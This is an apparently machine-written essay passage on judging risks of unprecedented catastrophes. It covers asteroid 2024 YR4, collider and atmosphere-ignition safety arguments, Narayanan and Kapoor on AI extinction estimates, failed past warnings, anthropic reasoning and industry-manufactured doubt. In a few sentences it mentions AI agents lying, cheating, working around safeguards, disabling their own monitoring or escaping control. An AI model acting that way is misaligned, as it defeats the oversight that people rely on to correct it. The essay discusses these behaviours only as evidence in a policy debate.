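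A nurse in a neonatal ward can meet both conditions. Some nurses notice that an infant has a dangerous infection before the blood tests come back positive, and they soon find out whether they were right. A stock trader fails the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. More experience doesn't help the trader because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

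Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Long-term political forecasting meets both conditions poorly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. According to Kahneman and Klein, such professionals often get good feedback on their short-term judgements, which makes them overconfident about long-term ones. Skill in one task therefore doesn't guarantee skill in a related one. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. This fits the results of the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which accuracy on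 short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of existential risk.

By these conditions, nobody has a trustworthy intuition about a catastrophe that has never happened, but the conditions don't apply to calculations that other people can check. An astronomer who can calculate an asteroid's orbit doesn't need an intuition about impacts, though she still needs feedback on what goes into the calculation.

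### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile first detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 40 to 90 metres wide. Automated systems soon calculated a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was big enough to devastate a local region but far too small to threaten humanity. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) show how the estimate changed.

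| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of impact |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The 3.1% was the highest impact probability that NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. Five days later the risk had practically vanished. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a well understood pattern, so the drop doesn't mean that the experts had raised a false alarm and then retreated.

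A simplified example shows why. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and that the Earth is on that line. The chance of impact is then 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. Further observations will probably shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance will then fall to zero. Nobody has made a mistake. If astronomers assign a 3.1% chance to 100 asteroids, about 97 of them should miss.

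Three centres calculated the risk from 2024 YR4, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and a third called NEODyS. Their results were close. ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8% on the day that NASA's reached 3.1%. But the centres used the same observations, which telescopes around the world had sent to a shared database, and the same theory of gravity. They were not three independent opinions by Goldman's standard. Their agreement made an arithmetical mistake unlikely, but an error in the shared data could have skewed all three results.

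Astronomers are better protected against that kind of error because they can check their predictions against new observations. The same calculation that gives the chance of impact in 2032 also predicts where the asteroid should appear tomorrow night, and anyone with a good enough telescope can look. This feedback is rapid and clear enough to meet Kahneman and Klein's standard, though it concerns the asteroid's position and not the impact. It also settles disagreements. If two centres had differed widely in January, the February observations would have moved both towards the same answer without either having to persuade the other.

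### Colliders and dense stars

Physicists can't observe a collider disaster developing, but they can look for places where similar collisions have already happened in nature. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva, critics worried about three ways its high-energy collisions might destroy the Earth. The collisions might push empty space into a lower energy state, starting a destructive bubble that would expand at the speed of light. They might create a clump of "strange matter", an exotic material that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or they might create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the planet.

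The first reply to all three fears relied on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with far more energy than any collider can produce. Since the Moon and the stars are still there, such collisions are presumably harmless.

This argument has a gap. Whatever a cosmic ray creates will usually keep moving very fast and may pass through the Earth, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave something nearly at rest, with time to do damage. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this gap for black holes in 2008 with a three-part argument. First, several theories imply that a black hole made in a collision would evaporate immediately. Second, a black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, and the Earth would stop a charged one even if a cosmic ray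 had made it. The Earth's survival would then show that these black holes are harmless.

The third layer applies if both of those arguments fail. White dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would capture even fast, uncharged black holes. If such black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would also have destroyed these stars long before they reached their observed ages. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

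### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the LHC to make a general point about tiny risks. A safety report can only give the probability of a catastrophe *if the report's own argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

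Suppose a report's estimate of the risk is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe if it does. The chance that the report is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is about one in a billion. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The earlier objection to Halstead's low estimate for climate change used the same kind of calculation.

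One chance in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but their arguments can be long. One analysis of strange matter took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk from an American collider, the RHIC, was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

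The safety argument was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety. People can only make that observation on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. After correcting for the effect, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The same effect limits what anyone can learn from the Earth's survival since the LHC started up in 2008.

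As Ord and his colleagues say, this episode proves that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument. But Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit was about 2,000 times lower than the original one. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so much depends on P(X | not A), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and his colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that chance is for the LHC. They calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it unwise to assume so low a value without a substantive argument. Many physicists would probably say that 0.15% is absurdly high, because most flaws in a safety report don't mean that the collider could destroy the planet.

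The formula rules out extreme confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below one in 10^40. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the combined probability would be ten thousand trillion times higher than Mangano's figure. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a low number, although the collider may well be perfectly safe.

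Additional arguments help more than additional experts. A thousand physicists who endorse one calculation may all have overlooked the same mistake. If three arguments each have one chance in a thousand of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. Giddings and Mangano's three arguments are not fully independent, since they share some physics, but the third relies on the observed ages of stars and would still hold despite many possible errors in the theory of black holes.

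### Igniting the atmosphere

The fear among Manhattan Project scientists that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere is a harder test, because they could not cite dense stars as evidence. Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942. A bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough for the reaction to spread around the world.

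Hans Bethe and others soon concluded that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Fusion between nitrogen nuclei in the air can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it as radiation. They found that the gas would lose energy faster at every temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they made assumptions that favoured ignition. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

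This agreement was based on theory, and it was correct. Physicists had some reason to trust the theory because they had tested what they knew about radiation and nuclear reactions in many laboratory experiments. They also only had to show that one quantity was larger than another, which is easier than predicting either exactly.

The same laboratory miscalculated the size of the Castle Bravo explosion in 1954. The bomb's designers expected it to be equivalent to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it was equivalent to 15 million. As Ord and his colleagues explain, the designers understood the theory but had left the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, out of their model. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where one man died. Both groups were leading experts who took the stakes seriously, and an outsider could hardly have known in advance which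 calculation to trust.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on AI

AI researchers can't check their predictions every night, and they have no equivalent of the dense stars. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should therefore ignore AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation, and they think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

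One way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. For extinction from AI, people have proposed extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

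A forecaster can also deduce the probability from an accepted theory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard asteroid impact as the exception among existential risks, because researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests helps researchers estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on governance, and nobody has an accepted model of either.

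People might still trust a forecaster's own judgement because of a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing that the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

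This last argument is strong against anyone who claims to know that the risk is 1% rather than one in a million, but weaker against higher estimates. By the same formula, someone who never went below 10% could be caught exaggerating after roughly ten thousand forecasts, or a million under the second rule. Few people make that many forecasts either, but the exaggeration is detectable in principle. The thought experiment also shows only that forecasters *could* be exaggerating. To argue that they are, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to selection effects among AI researchers and forecasters. They deliberately set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

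The collider formula helps show how AI differs from the other cases. Every estimate for an unprecedented catastrophe includes some guesswork, because nobody can calculate the chance of disaster if the main argument fails. For the LHC, that guess is multiplied by the small probability that the argument is flawed. For AI there is no widely accepted safety argument, so P(A) is low and the total is close to the guess. Reassuring estimates have the same problem. If a sceptic's argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is then 5%, the total is about 0.5%.

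More data alone would not close the gap. When a new observation of the asteroid 2024 YR4 arrived, the centres agreed on how far it should move their estimates, but AI experts have no agreed rule for updating theirs. One expert could take the 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a sign that AI agents will escape control, while another could take it as a sign that people notice such failures and fix them.

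Ord and his colleagues suggest testing a risk model against smaller, more common disasters of the same type. A theory that implied a 10% chance of extinction from AI would also have to predict how often lesser AI failures occur, and researchers could compare that prediction with the record. The test is harder to apply to AI than to asteroids, because a large asteroid obeys the same physics as a small one, while an AI takeover might require abilities that play no part in today's incidents.

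A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noticed another difference. Astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid on the assumption that nobody intervenes, and a government can then decide whether to deflect it. AI has no similar baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable so that people will buy them. The reader concluded that probabilities were useless here. That goes too far, since forecasters can give separate estimates for different policies or rates of progress. But a single figure for "the risk from AI" does depend on unstated assumptions about what people will do.

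### Acting without a reliable number

Several replies accept much of this criticism but dispute what follows from it. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that probabilities for rare and distant events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. Hickman worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, so she had a stake in the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible. Another reader of the essay, Aryeh Englander, thought that, given the uncertainty, policies should also be helpful if the risk is *high*. He also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. This seems right. They would need to show that restrictions do harm through a mechanism they can defend without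 a forecast, and they left that argument for a later essay.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already answered the main objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to ask experts for rough, contested probabilities, and they can't avoid it when doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good reply to anyone who would ignore a warning until it came with a proper frequency. But the Challenger engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights, which gave them much more feedback than AI researchers have on extinction.

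The phrase "big bang, low bar" means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to justify action. One objection is that someone could then block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This reply is circular against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they reject those probabilities. Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* makes a related complaint about people who say that even a 1% chance would be enough, arguing that an initially implausible claim needs extensive support before it deserves 1%.

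How much precision a policymaker needs depends on the policy. Suppose, for illustration, that preventing human extinction is worth $8 quadrillion, or $1 million for each person alive. A safety measure that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI is worthwhile if that risk is above about 0.001%. A pause in development that costs $5 trillion and removes half of the risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.125%. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% can still support the safety measure with confidence. To decide on the pause, they need to know whether the risk is above 0.125%, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify that judgement.

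The 2026 essay on Planned Obsolescence that discussed Arrhenius is unusual in taking both sides' concerns seriously. Its author strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger from AI but sympathises with their demand for scientific standards. Courts exclude even informative rumours because a system that admitted them would be easy to abuse. Science has similar rules, and the author fears that governments that relaxed them would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully.

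The author also thinks that these rules have a serious chance of getting people killed in the case of AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. A randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, suggested that AI tools from early 2025 made programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of doing their usual tasks without AI. In Shanteau's terms, the subject now changes too quickly for experts to learn from feedback.

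Even so, the author does not want to give up on scientific evidence. Ten or fifteen years ago, researchers could only speculate about AI agents lying, cheating or working around safeguards, but now they can study thousands of public examples. The author doubts that this evidence will ever be as robust as the evidence on greenhouse gases, but thinks it could support a consensus strong enough to justify serious technical standards. That is a more modest goal than agreeing on the probability of extinction. For instance, engineers could agree that a model that disables its own monitoring should not be sold, even if their estimates of that probability differ by a factor of a hundred.

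## Comparisons with past warnings that failed

Since nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, people sometimes judge warnings about AI by how earlier warnings about other things turned out. The blogger algon33 describes this argument in *The Doomers Were Right* and then disputes it. Critics once predicted that television would destroy people's ability to read and that coffee shops would destroy the social order, and Socrates feared that books would harm memory. The argument is that the world survived and prospered, so we should be very wary of anyone who wants to halt a new technology. Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI with fears about coffee.

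The argument is a simple induction. Most warnings of disaster have been wrong, and the warning about AI is a warning of disaster, so it is probably wrong too. The past warnings are the *reference class*, the group in which someone places a new case to estimate its outcome.

An estimate based on past warnings depends on which warnings are counted. A historian might collect 100 past warnings and find that 14 came true. Suppose preachers, journalists and campaigners gave 80 of them and were right 4 times, while scientists who could describe a physical mechanism gave the other 20 and were right 10 times. A warning from Geoffrey Hinton then has a 14% chance of being right if we group it with all the warnings, and a 50% chance if we group it with the scientists' warnings. Both figures are correct, so we can't choose between them using the historian's data. We would need some reason to think that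 whatever made the earlier warnings fail also applies to AI.

For any past warning, it helps to ask who gave it, whether experts agreed with it, and why the disaster didn't happen. The answers are quite different for the three cases that sceptics cite most often.

### Global cooling

More climate papers from 1965 to 1979 pointed to warming than to cooling, contrary to the popular story that scientists in the 1970s agreed an ice age was coming. For *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) searched journal archives for papers from those years on how the climate might change over the next decades or century. Of the 71 they found, 44 pointed to warming, 7 pointed to cooling, and 20 were neutral, for instance because they discussed both influences without saying which would be stronger. By 1983, other scientists had cited the warming papers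 2,043 times and the cooling papers 325 times.

Peterson and colleagues counted a study of the effects of doubled carbon dioxide as a warming paper even if it made no forecast, so their result partly reflects which causes scientists chose to study. The result is therefore weak evidence that scientists already agreed on warming, but strong evidence that they did not agree on cooling, since such an agreement would have produced many cooling papers and few warming ones. The field was more evenly divided at the start of the decade, with only five of the warming papers and three of the cooling ones published by the end of 1971.

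The warnings of global cooling came from a minority of scientists. Thermometers showed that the world had cooled since the 1940s, mainly in the Northern Hemisphere, and the climatologist Reid Bryson blamed dust and smoke from human activity. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that quadrupling this pollution could trigger an ice age. Critics soon found flaws in the calculation, and later work, some of it by Schneider, showed that it had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide. By 1978 James Hansen and his colleagues had tested a model on the cooling after a volcanic eruption in Bali and concluded that greenhouse warming was now the stronger influence.

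Much of the story comes from the press. A 1975 *Newsweek* article, "The cooling world", is often cited, but none of the four scientists it quoted by name made a forecast. Ten years after the count of papers appeared, Kirtley was still answering attempts to revive the story in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth* (2018). Global cooling is therefore a poor example of a mistaken expert consensus and a better one of scientists testing an alarming idea and dropping it within about ten years.

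### Famine

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed millions of people that decade, far fewer than he predicted.

Ehrlich was an expert on butterflies, not on farming or population. The people who did study those subjects were worried but divided. Among agronomists, William Paddock agreed with Ehrlich and had published *Famine 1975!* with his brother in 1967. Norman Borlaug, who had bred the high-yielding wheat then spreading through Asia, was more hopeful. In 1970 he said the new crops could feed the world for about three decades, but people would have to use that time to slow population growth. India's wheat harvest had already risen from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million.

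Demographers also disagreed. In 1967 Donald Bogue predicted that population growth would slow from then on and approach zero by about 2000, while Kingsley Davis argued that family planning programmes would not do enough to stop population growth. Bogue was right that growth would slow. The rate peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s, but it was still above 1% in 2000.

Experts thus agreed that the problem was serious, but not that mass starvation was inevitable. It is hard to credit Ehrlich's warning with helping to prevent the famines, as his defenders sometimes do, because he had said that no programme could prevent them, and Borlaug had already started his work in Mexico in the 1940s. Ehrlich was a scientist with a large audience, and he was wrong. His failure counts against anyone who predicts disaster with certainty while ignoring what people might do about it.

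### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Programmers agreed about this, because anyone could check it by reading the code or setting a computer's clock forward. The consequences were much less clear. Some people expected a few wrong bills, while the software engineer Edward Yourdon co-wrote a book advising families on how to cope with failures lasting from days to years. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

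One explanation is that the repairs worked. Engineers had found and fixed many faults that would have stopped payrolls or corrupted bank records, and some of the faults they missed did cause harm. A computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them a wrong estimate of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

The evidence against this explanation is that Italy and Russia had few serious problems, though they started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain. The many small firms that waited to see what broke also had few serious problems. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because countries that started late could use software that foreign suppliers had already corrected, and Russia relied less on computers. A firm with one faulty program could also fix it in a day, which a bank with thousands of connected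 programs could not.

If the Y2K bug had been about to shut down power and telephone networks for months, at least one badly prepared country should have had a long blackout, and none did. The repairs probably prevented a lot of expensive trouble, but the worst forecasts would probably have been wrong even without them. Whether "the experts" were wrong depends on whether the term means the programmers who said the code was faulty or the writers who said society might collapse.

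### Warnings that were right and reassurance that was wrong

It is just as easy to list warnings that proved right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the warning, and experts revised their estimates of the damage. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences projected an eventual loss of about 16% of the ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered that estimate to 2 to 4%. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which nobody had predicted. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

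The ozone case also shows why counting failed warnings can understate how often warnings are right. If governments had banned the gases in 1975, the hole might never have appeared, and people might now cite ozone as another false alarm. Suppose 20 of 100 warnings are correct, and people act in time to prevent 15 of those disasters. Only 5 disasters then happen, so the warnings appear to have been right 5% of the time instead of 20%.

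Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, lists other dangers that people underestimated until they had done great harm, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He adds that even the fear of coffee was not foolish, because kings worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and people who met in them did help organise revolutions in England and France.

People who warn about AI have their own favourite example, Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power. In September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said in a speech that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. Stuart Russell has used the story to warn against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible.

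Szilard had an idea but didn't know which element would make it work, and nobody did until after the discovery of fission in 1938. Rutherford was right that the methods of 1933 used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better method.

Alexander liked Russell's example at first, but later noticed that it has the same form as the coffee argument. Put unkindly, Russell's argument is that one thing turned out to be possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too. Alexander concludes that a single case can refute only people who claim complete certainty, and few people do.

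Someone who looks for a failed warning will find one whether 50% or 90% of all warnings fail, so their example isn't evidence for either figure over the other. A warning picked at random, by contrast, is 1.8 times as likely to have failed if the overall failure rate is 90% as it is if the rate is 50%, and ten picked at random are about 357 times as likely to have all failed. These likelihood ratios don't apply to ten hand-picked failures, which look like the same evidence but are almost no evidence of how often warnings fail.

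### Reference class tennis

Reference classes do help with some forecasts. *Inside Outside View* describes an experiment in which students predicted when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Those who pictured how, where and when they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while the others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. A student who ignored the details and looked up last year's date might well have made a more accurate prediction.

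*Inside Outside View* reports that the economist Robin Hanson thinks people should forecast the distant future by finding a class of similar cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it and rejects the other's. In one exchange, a defender of Hanson's method pointed out that people had repeatedly feared running out of coal, food or oil, and that the economy had kept growing each time. An opponent cited nuclear weapons, powered flight and the internet, which nobody could have foreseen by assuming that the future would resemble the past. The defender replied that none of these had changed the long-run rate of growth. By then they were disagreeing about what counted as a big change, which more examples could not have settled.

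*Multitudinous outside views* says the difficulty arises because a forecaster must decide which events are similar before calculating how often they happen. People have suggested several ways to make that decision less arbitrary.

One option is to use more than one reference class. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Daniel Kahneman, who advised people to look at the statistics for several classes and to think harder if they disagree. For AI, they disagree badly. New consumer products have mostly been safe, but the arrival of a more capable species has often been disastrous for others. Following Kahneman's advice therefore means examining the arguments about AI itself, which the comparison with past warnings was supposed to let us skip.

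Yudkowsky would accept a reference class only if the new case differs from its members no more than they differ from one another. Using last year's shopping to predict this year's easily meets this rule. But warnings about coffee, ice ages, famine and two-digit dates have so little in common that almost any new warning would meet it too. A class that loose can be useless, so its members must also share something that could explain their outcomes.

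Researchers can best avoid choosing convenient cases by fixing the selection rule before they look at what happened. They might take every report from 1950 to 2000 in which a national academy of sciences warned of at least a million deaths. One team would record who gave each warning, how many experts agreed, and what probability and date they gave. Another team would then use definitions written in advance to sort the outcomes into disasters that happened, disasters that people averted, and false alarms. The last two categories would be hard to separate, as the year 2000 bug shows, but people who disagreed would be working from the same list of cases.

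Alexander thinks nobody has established whether false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and that it may be impossible to do so. He also doubts that a fair sample would tell us much, because we usually have better evidence about whether a particular thing is dangerous. That seems too pessimistic, because the base rate would still matter a good deal even if it didn't settle the question. If 5% of the warnings in a fair sample had been correct, a person could start from 5% and then consider the evidence about AI. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the estimate to about 34%.

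### A record that can't include extinction

No survey of past warnings could find a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to do the survey. Some people argue that the record therefore hides the risk. In reply to those who mock past predictions of the end of the world, Cold Button Issues' *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues that for all we know "doomsday preachers may be great at their job", since we could only ever find ourselves in a world where such predictions had failed.

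*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that could have prevented them from existing. Suppose each planet has a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and life survives only one eruption in ten. Of 100 planets, 50 have no eruption and 5 have one that life survives. Only 5 of the 55 planets that still have life, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past, so the survivors' records show eruptions 5.5 times less often than they occur.

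Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this calculation but denies that survivors should correct their estimates upwards. The calculation takes the true rate as given and predicts what survivors will see, but survivors have to infer the rate from their evidence. That evidence includes their own survival, which would be very unlikely if deadly eruptions were common.

For example, a survivor who finds one eruption in 11 periods might compare two possible eruption rates, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11, using the same one-in-ten chance of surviving an eruption.

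| What the survivor knows | Probability if the rate is 1 in 2 | Probability if the rate is 1 in 11 | Ratio in favour of the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life lasted 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 |
| There was one eruption, given that life lasted | 39% | 9.9% | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 |

The middle row shows the supposed shadow. Given survival, a single eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. But survival itself favours the lower rate by 281 to 1, so together they favour the lower rate by 72 to 1. Someone who tosses a coin 11 times, gets one head, and compares the same two rates would get exactly the same ratio, because the deadliness of the eruptions cancels out.

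Defenders of the shadow can reply that a coin-tosser might have seen a different result, while nobody could have seen their own extinction. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian, Jill, who watches the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction and could have seen life on Earth end. If she and a human share everything they know about the Earth's history, it is hard to see why they should estimate the rate differently just because one of them is human. A commenter on Cold Button Issues' post made a similar point with a coin and a painted tile. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also disputed the effect before Thomas did.

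If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom's objection to the collider safety argument fails, because the Earth's survival was good evidence of safety.

Rose (2024) found the paper persuasive in a forum discussion titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, but one participant tried to defend a version of the shadow. Suppose the risk of extinction in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and both are equally likely at first. After surviving one period, a person should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%. If there are two inhabited planets, and people reason as though they were picked at random from everyone who ever exists, the figure is 38.5%, which is only slightly different. Another participant replied that the difference comes from this way of reasoning about who one might have been and has little to do with hidden catastrophes.

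Thomas's argument implies that failed prophecies of doom do count against the prophets. If ten of the preachers' predictions of the end had each had a 50% chance of being right, humanity would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving them all. Its survival is evidence that the preachers were less reliable than that. Their record is relevant to AI researchers only if the two groups reach their predictions in a similar way, which is again the question of reference classes.

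Humanity's survival is also much better evidence about old dangers than about new ones. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years. If natural causes gave a 1 in 14,000 risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so we can be fairly confident that asteroids and volcanoes are less dangerous than that. Advanced AI has existed for only a few years. If it carried a 1% risk of extinction each year, humanity would still have about a 90% chance of surviving the first ten, so a decade without disaster would barely help us distinguish that risk from no risk.

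## Comparing critics to climate change deniers

People who doubt the danger from AI often cite past warnings that failed, while people who fear it can point to companies that paid scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking and of burning fossil fuels. If scepticism about the danger from AI is like that, the sceptics' arguments are insincere and nobody needs to answer them. This comparison needs more evidence than most because it is a claim about people's motives as well as about what experts know.

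### How companies manufactured doubt

*Manufactured doubt* is doubt that people spread about a scientific finding to serve an interest rather than to improve knowledge. The best-known history of it, Oreskes and Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2011), follows a small group of prominent scientists who disputed the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

In December 1953, after experiments had linked tobacco tar to cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies hired a public relations firm. They also set up a research body, which became the Council for Tobacco Research, to produce studies that disputed mainstream science. The Los Angeles Times' *Seeds of doubt against climate science* (2010) quotes the line "Doubt is our product" from a 1969 industry memo. The companies only had to keep open the question of whether cigarettes were safe, because governments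 seldom regulate a product while scientists seem to disagree about it.

The physicist Frederick Seitz is a link between the tobacco campaign and climate change denial. After serving as president of the US National Academy of Sciences, he directed a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which later disputed the evidence for global warming, and in 1998 he wrote the covering letter for the Oregon Petition. Pomona College Magazine (2019) quotes Oreskes and Conway as saying that in more than 20 years these men did "almost no original scientific research" on the issues they spoke about.

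Four features set such campaigns apart from ordinary disagreement:

1. **Hidden funding.** Tobacco companies' lawyers selected and paid for research that appeared in journals as the scientists' own.
2. **Private knowledge that contradicted public claims.** In 1963 the chief lawyer of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a private memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the company's chief executive told Congress that he believed it was not. Exxon's scientists projected global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s, but in 2000 the company ran a newspaper advertisement under the title "Unsettled Science".
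3. **Attacks on settled findings.** The companies went on disputing the link between smoking and cancer for decades after medical scientists had accepted it.
4. **Attacks on people.** The campaigners went after the reputations of scientists whose results they disliked.

The list does not include having a financial interest, because drug companies have one in every trial they pay for and some of those trials are honest. It also does not include being wrong, because a tobacco company that doubted the link with cancer in 1950, when the evidence was still thin, might have been sincere. The second feature is the most damaging because it distinguishes lying from being mistaken, but outsiders usually learn of it last. In the tobacco case, they learned of it only after lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of documents.

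### Baum's concern about superintelligence

In 2018 Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, asked whether the tobacco strategy could spread to the debate about superintelligence. His *October Newsletter* announced two papers on the subject. In the first he distinguished *intellectual* scepticism, whose purpose is to understand a question better, from *politicised* scepticism, whose purpose is some other result, such as stopping a law. He accepted that both motives can lie behind a single statement.

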